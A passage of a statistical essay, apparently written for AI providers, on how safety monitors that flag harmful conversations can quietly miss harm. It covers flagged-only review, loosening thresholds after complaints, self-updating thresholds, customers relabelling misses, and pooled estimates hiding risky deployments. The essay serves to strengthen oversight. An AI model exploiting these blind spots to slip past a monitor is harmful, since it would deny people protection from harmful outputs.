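| Harmless cases flagged | 110 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
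| Accuracy | 88% | 94% |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |

Accuracy and F1 both improve while the number of misses quadruples.

The level of F1 does put a loose limit on the miss rate in the test data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful cases caught. Precision can't exceed 1, so a monitor with an F1 of F has a miss rate of at most

2(1 − F)/(2 − F).

With an F1 of 0.793, the median that Jev reached with ten labels, the miss rate can be as high as 34%. For a given accuracy, the miss rate is at most (1 − accuracy)/π, where π is the base rate. With 86.5% accuracy and a base rate of 14%, it can be as high as 96%.

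These limits apply only to the cases tested, so a provider that chooses a threshold by F1 or accuracy still has to count the misses separately and use the number of harmful cases to calculate an upper bound on the miss rate.

### How medical statisticians choose an update

Hospitals face a similar choice when they adopt a risk model developed elsewhere. Medical statisticians commonly consider three updates. The smallest is to re-estimate only the model's intercept, which shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount. The next is to re-estimate the intercept and an overall slope. The largest is to re-estimate the intercept and the weight of every predictor, such as age or blood pressure. Only the largest can change how the model ranks patients, but for a model with ten predictors it means fitting eleven numbers instead of one or two.

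The smaller updates also need fewer patients. In blood-clot simulations by Snell and colleagues, measuring the ratio of observed to expected clots took fewer events than measuring the slope. That ratio mainly reflects whether the intercept is right.

A hospital could simply choose the update that fits its own patients best, but the largest one will always fit the data used to estimate it at least as well as the others. A closed testing procedure guards against this. It starts by comparing the full revision with the original model:

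1. If the full revision doesn't fit significantly better than the original model, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the full revision with the new intercept alone. If the revision isn't significantly better, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the new intercept and slope. If the revision isn't significantly better, use those two.
4. Otherwise, adopt the full revision.

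If the original model is correct, the hospital changes it only when the first test gives a false positive. With tests at the 5% level, that happens about 5% of the time. Testing each update separately against the original would give the hospital three chances to make an unnecessary change.

A provider could use the same procedure to choose between a shift, a slope and a retrained monitor, but it would need to interpret the result differently. With very few harmful cases, the tests will rarely detect that the monitor misses too many of them. Keeping the default may be sensible, but a non-significant result is not evidence that it catches enough harm. The tests also measure how well the probabilities fit overall and give no extra weight to misses.

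The help desk's five harmful conversations are too few to fit a slope or a curve, or to retrain the monitor. Its 400 harmless conversations can help set a threshold that reduces false alarms. Telling the monitor that the conversation comes from a veterinary practice might help more, but it would change the scores, so the provider would have to measure both error rates again.

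## How sparse local data loosens a safety default unnoticed

A deployment like the help desk has far more harmless examples than harmful ones, so its provider can end up with a looser monitor than it would knowingly choose, even if nobody makes an obvious mistake.

### Complaints about false alarms

Suppose the help desk has 10,000 conversations a month, five of them harmful. With a false-positive rate of 3% and a miss rate of 20%, the monitor raises about 300 false alarms and misses one harmful conversation. If users report one false alarm in twenty and nobody reports the miss, the provider receives 15 complaints, all about false alarms.

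The provider loosens the threshold, which cuts the false-positive rate to 1% but doubles the miss rate to 40%. Complaints fall to five a month, while misses rise to two and still go unreported. As far as the provider can tell, the change worked, and the five remaining complaints seem like a reason to loosen the threshold again.

Reducing false alarms without tracking misses can let many more threats through. When Bista and colleagues used GPT-4o as an email filter, an ordinary threshold flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails and missed 11% of malicious or unwanted ones. The threshold that guaranteed a false-positive rate of at most 1% flagged 0.1% and missed 44%. On their test set, this meant about 55 fewer false alarms and 1,300 more misses. GPT-4o's coarse scores made the tradeoff unusually bad, and Bista and colleagues would reject that setting. Because they chose the threshold to meet a target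 rather than to satisfy customers, the claim that complaints loosen real monitors remains an inference from who notices each kind of error.

A provider can check its record of threshold changes for this pressure. If nearly all local changes loosen the monitor, and the provider justified them by citing false alarms without a measured miss rate, it is probably making these changes because of complaints.

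### Reviewing only what the monitor flags

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations will never find a miss. Suppose a deployment has 100,000 conversations, and the monitor flags 3,000 of them.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 2,940 | All |
| Not flagged | 40 | 96,960 | None |

The reviewers find 60 harmful conversations, all of which the monitor flagged, so the apparent miss rate is zero. The true miss rate is 40%, but the apparent rate would be zero no matter how many harmful conversations the monitor missed.

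Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when the patients who get the definitive test are mainly those who screened positive. Machine learning researchers call the wider problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to Begg and Greenes in 1983 and selective labels to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies, and another that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

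The warning sign is that the monitor flagged every known harmful case, as it did with the help desk's five harmful conversations. If the provider knows about those five only because they were flagged, the default threshold could not have missed any of them, so the 45% upper bound calculated earlier does not apply to its miss rate. The five would still provide some evidence about how many currently flagged harmful cases a looser threshold would let through.

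*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read every conversation confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate missed them because it responded only to technical failures and a few fixed checks, not because its threshold was badly set. It did not use the notes of a language model that also judged the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, those notes recorded a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed all 125. Most of the defects concerned ordering rather than safety, but the statistical problem is the same. When a check reports no failures, no formula can recover the true failure rate from its output alone.

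### Estimating misses from random reviews

To find misses, the provider has to review a random sample of unflagged conversations. It records each conversation's probability of selection, q, and gives each one it reviews a weight of 1/q. The estimated miss rate is then

(total weight of unflagged harmful cases) / (total weight of all harmful cases found).

In the example, reviewers could read one in every 20 unflagged conversations, or 4,850 in all. They would expect to find two harmful ones, each with a weight of 20. The 60 flagged harmful conversations each have a weight of one because reviewers read every flagged conversation. The estimated share of harmful conversations that went unflagged is therefore 40/(60 + 40), or 40%, which is correct.

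*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this formula for a content-quality filter at Pinterest. Reviewers check the items the filter escalates, but see only an audit sample of those it passes. The estimated miss rate was 13.18%, slightly lower than the previous system's, although the new filter passed about twice as many items. The team capped very large weights, which makes the estimate more stable but can undercount misses among the items auditors check least.

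The estimate is very noisy when reviewers find few misses. In the example, the same monitor could produce any of these results:

| Harmful cases in the sample | Estimated miss rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 13% |
| 1 | 25% | 27% |
| 2 | 40% | 28% |
| 3 | 50% | 19% |
| 4 or more | 57% or higher | 14% |

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) found the same weakness in medical screening. In their hypothetical example, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan appears to miss 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 detected cancers and 50 missed ones, a miss rate of 43%. If doctors had found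 one cancer in those 40 patients instead of five, the corrected miss rate would be 13%, and if they had found none, zero.

Cronin and Vickers point to the same problem in a study of 435 women, which reported a corrected detection rate of 100% for a cervical cancer test because it had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%. A provider that finds no misses should therefore report an upper bound on the miss rate as well as the estimate. If the 4,850 reviews in the example found no misses, the 95% upper bound would still be about 49%.

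The provider can get a more precise estimate by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 35 of the 40 missed conversations are among the 4,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones. If reviewers read half of those 4,000 and one in 40 of the rest, about 4,300 conversations in total, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 28 to 15, with fewer reviews than before. But if most misses have low scores, the estimate can be less precise than with uniform sampling, because each miss found there has a weight of 40. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that highly variable weights can reduce precision.

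Reviewers can also save work by checking less about each unflagged case. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, uses a keyword-style screen that flags a fraction of a percent of the reports. It examines those closely, then takes a large random sample of the rest and checks only whether a pregnant person appears in each report.

Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of selection. *TriDrive* (2026), a paper on driver monitoring, makes this point about groups with no sampled cases. If a provider never reviews conversations in a language, its estimate leaves out the misses in that language. The weights are also wrong if reviewers pick conversations that look suspicious instead of following the random sample.

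Weighting also magnifies the label errors described earlier. If one in a thousand harmless conversations is again mislabeled, the miss rate estimated from the 4,850 reviews would rise from 40% to nearly 70%.

### Rewarding lucky deployments

Random reviews create a new temptation to loosen the threshold wherever they find no misses. Suppose a provider has 200 identical deployments and expects its reviews to find an average of one miss per quarter in each. If misses occur independently, the number found in a deployment follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one. The probability of finding none is e^(−1), or about 37%, so reviews will find no misses in about 74 of the 200 deployments each quarter by chance.

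These 74 deployments are no safer than the others. If the provider loosens their thresholds and this raises misses by half, it should expect to find about 110 misses in them the next quarter. About 16 of the 74 would still have a clean record and might look ready for further loosening. Requiring three clean quarters in a row reduces the problem, but about ten of the 200 identical deployments would still pass.

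When deployments differ, a clean quarter, meaning one with no discovered misses, carries some information. Suppose that half of 200 deployments average 0.5 discovered misses per quarter and the other half average 1.5. About 83 would have a clean quarter, including 22 from the more dangerous half. If their thresholds stayed the same, those 83 would average about 0.77 discovered misses in the next quarter. A shrinkage estimate would come close to this figure, but a provider that took the clean records at face value would expect no misses.

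The provider can test for luck by looking at all the counts together. If 200 identical deployments average one miss each, about 74 should have none, 74 should have one, 37 should have two, and 16 should have more. The variance of the counts should also be close to their mean of 1, whereas the two kinds of deployment just described would give a variance of 1.25. Another sign of luck is that misses return the next quarter in deployments whose thresholds the provider did not change.

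These figures come from arithmetic, but researchers do seem to mistake chance for local differences. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 172 studies that tested depression questionnaires, typically on about 20 people with depression. In 76% of the studies, the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those studies, the researchers recommended their own cutoff for their population.

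### Choosing and testing a threshold on the same cases

Levis and colleagues then checked how much such cutoffs would vary if the populations did not differ. They pooled data on 44,503 people, a tenth of whom had major depression, and drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes. In each sample, they found the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of people with depression whom the questionnaire flags) and specificity (the share of people without depression whom it doesn't flag).

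The best cutoff in the full data was 8. In samples of 100 people, the apparent best cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and in samples of 1,000 it still ranged from 5 to 11. The chosen cutoffs also looked better than they were, because the researchers tested each cutoff on the same people they had used to choose it.

| People in each sample | Average error in sensitivity, cutoff chosen on the sample | Average error in sensitivity, cutoff fixed at 8 |
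|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

If a monitor's sensitivity were overestimated by 6.4 points, its miss rate would look 6.4 points too low. The small samples caused almost no bias when the cutoff was fixed in advance. Specificity was also nearly unbiased, probably in part because each sample contained about nine times as many people without depression as with it. A provider with many harmless cases and few harmful ones could likewise estimate its false alarm rate with little bias but underestimate its miss rate.

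Suppose the help desk's provider chooses the loosest threshold that still catches all five harmful conversations, which is the lowest of their five scores. The miss rate on those five is zero by construction. But a sixth harmful conversation from the same distribution has a one-in-six chance of scoring lower than all five, so the expected miss rate on new cases is about 17%.

The provider can expose this problem by leaving out one case at a time, refitting the threshold on the other four, and checking whether it catches the fifth. When the lowest-scoring case is left out, the refitted threshold misses it, so the miss rate is one in five. A large jump in the threshold when one case is left out is another sign that the setting depends too much on a few examples.

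### Fewer alarms, fewer labels

Loosening a threshold also reduces the evidence that could show the change was a mistake. If the provider in the earlier example loosens its threshold and still reviews only flagged conversations, it will no longer review the ones that only the old threshold would have flagged.

| | Default threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged and reviewed | 3,000 | 1,000 |
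| Harmful conversations found | 60 | 45 |
| Precision | 2% | 4.5% |
| Apparent miss rate | 0% | 0% |
| True miss rate | 40% | 55% |

Reviewers no longer find 15 harmful conversations, so the deployment seems less harmful than it is. They also have less work, and a larger share of alarms is correct.

The provider should therefore be suspicious if confirmed harm drops right after a threshold change. It can check by continuing to review all or a random sample of the conversations that score between the old and new thresholds, even though they no longer raise alarms.

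Computer scientists call this the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a learner who judges apples by their appearance and finds out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. One remedy is to taste some apples the learner would otherwise leave alone. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an algorithm that does this at random and counts errors separately for different kinds of action. A provider could similarly count errors separately for each type of harm, and review more unflagged conversations after it loosens a threshold.

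Retraining on selective labels can do more damage than a poor threshold. In an offline test, Gao and colleagues retrained Pinterest's filter on examples it appeared to have got wrong. When set to pass the lower-scoring half of items, the retrained filter missed 72% of the bad ones, compared with 16% after retraining on a random selection. They suggest that the filter had overfitted to distorted labels. Reviewers mostly see escalated items, so many of the filter's known errors were probably false alarms, and retraining on those would have made it pass more items.

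### Thresholds that update themselves

An automatic system can repeat this cycle without any human decision. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, proposes a method that adjusts a threshold continuously as the base rate changes. For each case, it estimates how many times more likely the evidence would be if the case were harmful than if it were harmless. It flags the case when this likelihood ratio exceeds

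c × (1 − π)/π,

where π is the estimated base rate and c is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The lower the estimated base rate, the stronger the evidence the monitor needs before it raises an alarm.

If a provider estimated π from flagged cases alone, its estimate in the earlier example would be 0.06% instead of the true 0.1%. The required likelihood ratio would rise by two-thirds, so the monitor would flag fewer harmful cases and the next estimate would be even lower.

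Alsulaimawi's method needs no human labels and estimates π partly from the model's own confident predictions. When harm is rare, confident "harmless" predictions greatly outnumber confident "harmful" ones, which biases the estimate downwards. The estimate also depends on the current threshold, which depends on the previous estimate. Alsulaimawi limits this feedback by capping the size of each update and adding a second estimate that doesn't depend on the threshold.

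Even with these safeguards, the method failed when the model's scores were badly calibrated. In tests on tabular data with simulated shifts, it fell behind a competing method at an ECE of about 0.20, and above 0.25 it did worse than a method that didn't adapt. Alsulaimawi attributes this to the feedback loop amplifying errors. The comparison used F1, so it doesn't show whether the extra errors were misses. Alsulaimawi recommends turning on the updates only when ECE is below 0.05. The compliance detector described earlier would not have met that limit across domains. If a threshold rises steadily while random reviews show no fall in the base rate, the provider should suspect a feedback loop.

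A clinical simulation shows how such a loop can escape notice. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used records from 31,269 intensive care stays to study a model that predicts death. If doctors believe a false prediction of death and give only palliative care, the patient may die, and the record will appear to confirm the prediction. To simulate this, the researchers relabeled such patients as having died and repeatedly updated the model on the new records.

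After every update, the researchers reset the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at its target on the combined original and new records. But on clean test data, the rate kept rising because some of the labels used to set the threshold were wrong. The AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, stayed stable, so a team that tracked only that metric would have seen no problem.

The loop in this simulation increased false alarms, not misses. A monitor retrained on data that counts every unflagged conversation as harmless could plausibly start to miss more harmful ones, but Adam and colleagues did not test that. They suggest checking whether the model's detection rate on newly labelled data rises significantly after deployment, which may mean that its predictions are creating the labels. The equivalent sign for a safety monitor is an apparent miss rate that falls after launch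 even though nobody has improved the monitor.

The best remedy Adam and colleagues tested was to exclude from the update data every case the model had predicted as positive. For a safety monitor, the equivalent would be to exclude unflagged conversations that nobody has reviewed. The researchers rule out random treatment decisions because doctors would lose trust in an inconsistent model. A provider can avoid that problem by randomising which conversations its staff review, without changing which ones the monitor blocks.

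### Evidence shaped by the customer

A customer that benefits from a looser threshold may also influence the evidence for it. It may supply some of the labels, know when a trial is running, or affect which traffic the provider sees. Bista and colleagues warn that contaminated calibration examples directly threaten the assumption behind their false-alarm guarantee. They did not test such an attack, so this risk is an inference from the customer's incentives and access to the data.

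The customer can bias the sample without meaning to. If it reports only the alarms that annoy its staff, the monitor will look worse than it is. A few labels matter most when data are scarce. For example, if a test requires 59 harmful cases and no misses, and the monitor misses one, relabelling that case as harmless removes the only failure.

The provider can compare the customer's labels with independent reviewers' labels on the same random sample, and traffic during the trial with traffic before and after it. A difference in either doesn't prove manipulation, since the help desk's vets may understand drug doses better than the provider's staff. But the provider should explain it before using the data to loosen the threshold.

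## How pooling can hide a dangerous deployment

Shrinkage keeps a provider from mistaking luck for a local difference, but it can hide a real one. Suppose a monitor misses 12 of the 20 harmful cases that reviewers find in one deployment. The prior used earlier for miss rates has a mean of 20% and counts for as much as 20 cases, so the combined estimate is 16/40, or 40%. That is a better estimate than 60% if several of the 12 misses were bad luck, but it is a third too low if the monitor really misses 60% of the harm there.

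For a deployment whose true value lies a distance d from the shrinkage target, the expected squared error is

w²V + (1 − w)²d².

This is larger than V, the error of the local estimate alone, when d² > 2τ² + V. If the linking equation is right, fewer than 16% of deployments lie that far out, so shrinkage still lowers the average error. In Raj's test, shrinkage predicted 77.3% of raters better than their own separate lines did. But it makes estimates worse for unusual deployments, which include the most dangerous ones.

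### Medicare's small hospitals

The best-documented case of this problem comes from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Its Hospital Compare website published the share of each hospital's heart attack patients who died within 30 days, which is about 15% nationally. Some hospitals treat only a few such patients a year, so Medicare used a hierarchical model:

log-odds of death = α_h + the effect of the patient's risk factors, where α_h ~ N(μ, τ²).

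The term α_h is the effect of hospital h, which the model shrinks towards μ, the average for all hospitals.

Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) checked the model on 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated death rates at hospitals with few heart attack patients, where results are typically worse. Adding each hospital's volume of these patients to the model significantly improved its predictions.

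Two of those researchers, Jeffrey Silber and Paul Rosenbaum, returned to the question with George, Ročková and others in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015), using newer data on 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals. They found that the raw death rate fell steadily as hospital volume rose. Medicare's model attributed the higher rates at small hospitals to sicker patients, so those hospitals looked about average after adjustment.

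No single small hospital had enough patients to contradict that result, but together the small hospitals did. George and colleagues draw a general test from this: predictions for individual units should add up to what the data show about the group.

Their simplest remedy was to let the shrinkage target depend on volume:

μ_h = γ₀ + γ₁ × log(volume + 1).

The estimate of γ₁ was −0.106 (95% interval −0.116 to −0.096). At that slope, a patient with a 15% risk of death at a hospital that treats 1,000 heart attacks in three years would have a risk of about 22% at a hospital that treats ten.

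In a more flexible version of the model, the variance of the hospital effects also depended on volume, and was about three times as large at the smallest hospitals as at those with 1,000 patients. Using a single τ² for all hospitals would therefore shrink the small hospitals' estimates too much, even if the target were right. Each extension of the model better predicted deaths in the six months after the period used to fit it.

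### The case for a single target

After Silber and colleagues' criticism, Medicare commissioned a review from a committee of statisticians. The resulting report, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), defends shrinkage itself. A hospital with two heart attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, while its true rate almost certainly lies between 5% and 25%. Publishing the observed rate would mislead patients more than publishing a figure near the average. Such small caseloads were common in 2006, when the median hospital had 15 Medicare heart attack patients and a quarter had fewer than five.

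The committee was more divided about the target. It made it a top priority to evaluate targets based on hospital characteristics, but neither endorsed nor rejected the use of volume, for three reasons:

- A low-volume target would be unfair to small hospitals that perform well.
- Low volume may be a result of poor care, if patients avoid bad hospitals, and not only a cause of it.
- Small hospitals may treat patients who are sicker in ways that the records don't show.

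The link between volume and deaths was fairly well established. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) found it for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia in about 3.5 million hospital stays. George and colleagues later partly addressed the question of causation by using hospital bed counts from 2008, before their study period, and found that hospitals with fewer beds also had higher death rates.

These objections matter less for a safety monitor. Medicare was judging hospitals, so it mattered whether a high death rate was the hospital's fault. A provider that sets a threshold needs to know how much harm gets through, whatever the reason. If small deployments have higher miss rates because their harmful cases are harder to recognise, the provider should still expect more misses there. This is still unfair to good small deployments, which get a stricter threshold than they need.

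### When small or new deployments differ

Medicare's model treated hospitals as exchangeable. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, gives a practical way to think about this assumption. Someone who saw all the results without their labels should not be able to use the results to guess which label belongs to which result. A provider could apply this to a list of miss rates without customer names. If the high rates probably belong to the small customers, the deployments are not exchangeable.

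Suppose 150 of a provider's 200 deployments are large and have a miss rate of 15%, while 50 are small and have a miss rate of 35%. The average is 20% and the standard deviation is 8.7 percentage points. The beta prior with a = 4 and b = 16 has the same mean and almost the same standard deviation, so the provider could not detect the higher-risk group from those two figures alone.

If each small deployment has five known harmful cases, the monitor misses 1.75 of them on average. The average estimated miss rate for a small deployment is (4 + 1.75)/25, or 23%, but the true rate is 35%. The large deployments have enough data to correct a wrong target and the small ones don't, so almost all of the error is in the small deployments' estimates.

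The provider can detect this by checking the group's predictions against new data. At a 23% miss rate, it would expect about 58 misses in the small deployments' next 250 harmful cases. It would find about 88, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance.

It can then give small deployments their own target. But grouping similar deployments lowers τ² within each group, which strengthens the shrinkage. The estimate for a small deployment with an unusually low miss rate would then move further towards 35%. The group must also contain enough deployments for its target to be estimated well.

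This problem is worse for new deployments, because with no local data the estimate is just the target. They might differ from established ones because the product is new or because their users make requests the monitor has never seen. A better target for a new customer may be the miss rates of earlier customers in their first few months, since established customers' current rates don't reflect whatever was different at the start.

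### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Even with a well-chosen target, some deployments will be unusual for reasons that nobody recorded. In the early 1970s, Efron and Morris proposed the limited translation rule, which applies ordinary shrinkage but never moves an estimate more than D standard errors from the local value. This keeps the expected squared error for any one deployment to at most (1 + D²)V, which is twice that of the local estimate when D = 1. Ordinary shrinkage has no upper limit on this error. The rule therefore adds a guarantee for each deployment to Li and Yang's results, which covered only the average.

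Another approach is to use a mixture prior, which allows for outliers. It combines a narrow distribution based on the pool with a much wider one, and gives each a starting probability. If the local data would be surprising under the narrow distribution, Bayes' rule shifts probability to the wide one, and the estimate stays closer to the local data. In clinical trials, statisticians use mixtures of this kind called robust meta-analytic-predictive priors, in which the narrow part comes from earlier trials.

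The table compares these methods for two deployments with the same local miss rate. The pool centres on 20% with τ = 0.5 on the log-odds scale. The mixture starts with a 10% probability on a wide distribution with the same centre but τ = 2.

| Method | 12 of 20 missed | 3 of 5 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Local rate | 60% | 60% |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 40% | 27% |
| Limited translation with D = 1 | 49% | 38% |
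| Mixture prior | 48% | 31% |

For the deployment with 20 cases, the mixture raises the probability of the wide distribution from 10% to 45%. With five cases, that probability rises only to 14%, because three misses in five are not very surprising even under the narrow distribution.

Ash and colleagues warn of this weakness in their discussion of hospitals with few deaths. They find the same weakness in a heavy-tailed prior, Student's t-distribution. In their example, a t prior with five degrees of freedom gives almost the same estimates as a normal prior until the local value is about two standard errors from the centre. Beyond that, it shrinks estimates less. Heavy-tailed priors therefore protect unusual deployments that have a fair amount of data, but not small ones like the hospitals that Medicare's model got wrong.

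Limited translation helps both deployments in the table, but it also limits useful shrinkage. If the linking equation is right, the cap raises the average expected squared error by about 4% for deployments with the same sampling variance as the first, and by about 37% for those with the same sampling variance as the second.

A provider could also publish the local estimate next to the combined one. Ash and colleagues describe unpublished work by Wolfe and Kalbfleisch, who compared hierarchical models with separate estimates for each medical centre. The hierarchical models had lower error on average, but they had higher error for exceptional centres and were substantially less likely to detect them. The separate estimates had wider confidence intervals.

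### Borrowing evidence in clinical trials

Drug regulators have to decide how far evidence from one group of patients can stand in for evidence from another. The FDA accepted such borrowing when it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, in 2022. The drug's main analysis formally combined a late-stage trial with an earlier one.

The nonbinding 2026 draft permits borrowing but calls for strong justification. A company should specify its prior in advance, explain why the outside evidence is relevant, and show that it didn't pick only favourable studies. It should also simulate what would happen if the new patients differed from the earlier ones, including if the drug didn't work for the new patients at all.

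One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the problem of a small deployment. If a company gives adult results full weight when analysing a trial in children, those results may meet the standard for success by themselves, and would often overwhelm the children's data whatever the trial found. The agency therefore often prefers a prior centred on a similar benefit but with more uncertainty.

A provider can reduce the weight of outside evidence by a fixed amount or by an amount that depends on how well it agrees with local evidence. The fixed method is simpler. If a provider halves the weight of its miss-rate prior from 20 cases to 10, the estimate for a deployment with 12 misses in 20 cases rises from 40% to 14/30, or 47%. But the estimates for all other deployments also become noisier.

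Some methods, such as mixture priors, borrow less when the sources conflict. The FDA notes that they often perform better for this reason, but they require more choices, including the starting probabilities in a mixture. A provider should make those choices before it sees a deployment's results. Otherwise it could pick whichever prior supports the threshold it already wants.

### How many deployments are dangerous

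Even if each combined estimate is as accurate as possible, together they understate how much deployments differ. The deployments' true values have a variance of τ², but the combined estimates have a variance of only wτ². The local estimates overstate the differences, with a variance of τ² + V.

Suppose again that miss rates centre on 20% with τ = 0.5, and that each of 200 deployments has about 30 known harmful cases. V is then about 0.21 and w is 0.55.

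| | Deployments above a 40% miss rate |
|---|---|
| True values | 5 |
| Combined estimates | 1 |
| Local estimates | 15 |

A provider that used the combined estimates to count dangerous deployments would find about one when there are five. Using the local rates instead would give three times the true number.

Constrained estimation, which Malay Ghosh developed in a general form in 1992, makes the estimates vary as much as the true values do. When all units have the same V, it does this by replacing the weight w with its square root. Here that raises the weight from 0.55 to 0.74, so a deployment with a local rate of 60% would get an estimate of 48% instead of 40%. The change also increases the average expected squared error by about 15%.

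Wei Shen and Thomas Louis went further in 1998 with triple-goal estimates, which are designed to give good values for individual units, good ranks and an accurate overall distribution. The method estimates the distribution of the true values, ranks the units by their expected rank, then assigns them values from that distribution in rank order. According to Ash and colleagues, who included Louis, this loses very little of the accuracy of ordinary shrinkage. A provider can use it to estimate roughly how many deployments have a high miss rate, but when data are sparse, the ranks remain uncertain, so the provider may still identify the wrong ones.

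### The probability of exceeding a limit

To find dangerous deployments, a provider needs to know how likely each one is to exceed an acceptable limit. The combined estimate is the mean of the posterior distribution, the range of values that remain plausible after seeing the data. It doesn't give that probability, because two deployments can have the same mean but very different ranges.

Take two deployments with the usual miss-rate prior of a = 4 and b = 16, and a limit of 30%.

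| | 1 of 5 missed | 20 of 100 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Local miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| Posterior mean | 20% | 20% |
| Probability that the true rate is above 30% | 11% | 0.6% |

Statisticians call the last row the exceedance probability. For the first deployment, it is the area to the right of 0.3 under the density of a beta distribution with parameters 4 + 1 and 16 + 4. A list sorted by posterior mean would rank the two deployments equally, although the first is almost 20 times as likely to be over the limit.

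Ash and colleagues recommended this measure for a US rule that penalised hospitals when the ratio of actual to expected readmissions was above 1. A hospital with 11 readmissions against an expected 10 received the same penalty as one with 110 against 100. With a prior that adds almost no information, the probability that the true ratio is above 1 is about 58% for the first hospital and 83% for the second. Ash and colleagues proposed penalising a hospital only if this probability exceeded a chosen level, or making the penalty proportional to the probability. The FDA describes a similar criterion for drug trials, where a trial succeeds if there is a high enough probability that the benefit exceeds a minimum.

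An exceedance probability depends on the prior, so it can't correct a bad shrinkage target. Under the usual prior, the veterinary help desk's estimated miss rate was 16%. If reviewers found its five harmful conversations independently of the monitor's alarms, the probability that its miss rate is above 30% is about 4%. But suppose miss rates in small deployments centre on 35%, and a prior for them also has the weight of 20 cases. With the same five conversations, the help desk's posterior mean is then 28%, and the probability of a miss rate above 30% is about 39%.

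## A decision rule for tightening and loosening

To turn an exceedance probability into a decision, the provider has to set a limit on the miss rate and decide how high a chance of exceeding that limit it will accept. It also has to check that the change is worth making, which depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Write c_F for the cost of a false alarm and c_M for the cost of a miss. Suppose a looser threshold lowers the false-positive rate by Δf and raises the miss rate by Δm. The expected saving per case is

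(1 − π) × Δf × c_F − π × Δm × c_M.

This is positive when

c_M/c_F < (1 − π)Δf/(πΔm).

In the earlier example of a help desk with 10,000 conversations a month, loosening the threshold removed about 200 false alarms a month and added one miss. The change lowers the expected loss only if a miss is less than 200 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm takes up half a minute of a vet's time, loosening the threshold would save an hour and 40 minutes of work a month but miss one more harmful conversation.

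Expected loss depends only on the average of the plausible values of Δm, so it doesn't reflect how uncertain Δm is. That uncertainty matters because the provider's loss figures are rough guesses, and many of the people a miss harms are outside the deployment and have no say in the decision. Attackers who discover a weakly monitored deployment may move there, which would raise the base rate along with the miss rate. Before loosening, the provider should therefore also require that the posterior probability of the miss rate exceeding its limit be small.

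How small depends on the cost of each kind of wrong decision. Let P be the probability that the miss rate is above the limit, K_A the cost of approving a request that should fail, and K_R the cost of refusing one that should pass. Approving has an expected cost of P × K_A and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − P) × K_R, so approving is cheaper when

P < K_R/(K_A + K_R).

A tolerance of 5% therefore implies that a wrong approval is 19 times as costly as a wrong refusal.

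### The help desk's request

Suppose the provider sets a limit of 15% and a tolerance of 5%, and that the help desk's five harmful conversations came from random reviews. This example assumes a better monitor than the earlier examples, where the pool's average miss rate at the default threshold was 20%, already above this limit. At the looser threshold the help desk wants, the pool's miss rates follow a Beta(2, 18) distribution, which has a mean of 10% and puts about 20% of deployments above the limit.

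The monitor catches all five conversations at the looser threshold, so the posterior distribution is Beta(2, 23). Its mean is 2/25, or 8%. The probability that the miss rate is above 15% is

0.85^24 + 24 × 0.15 × 0.85^23 ≈ 0.106.

That is about 11%, more than twice the tolerance, so the request fails. The looser threshold is still probably acceptable, by odds of about eight to one. The provider refuses because five cases are too few, not because it has found the help desk dangerous.

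If the monitor caught six more harmful conversations without a miss, the probability would fall to 4.8% and the request would pass. Eleven catches are enough with the pooled prior, while an exact 95% bound using only local data requires 19. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, the provider would review about 16,000 fewer conversations with the prior. One miss would raise the requirement to 21 cases with the prior and 30 without it.

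The smaller sample also makes a bad deployment more likely to pass. The table shows the probability of a clean record for three possible true miss rates at the looser threshold.

| True miss rate | 11 catches in a row | 19 catches in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 38% |
| 15% | 17% | 5% |
| 20% | 9% | 1% |

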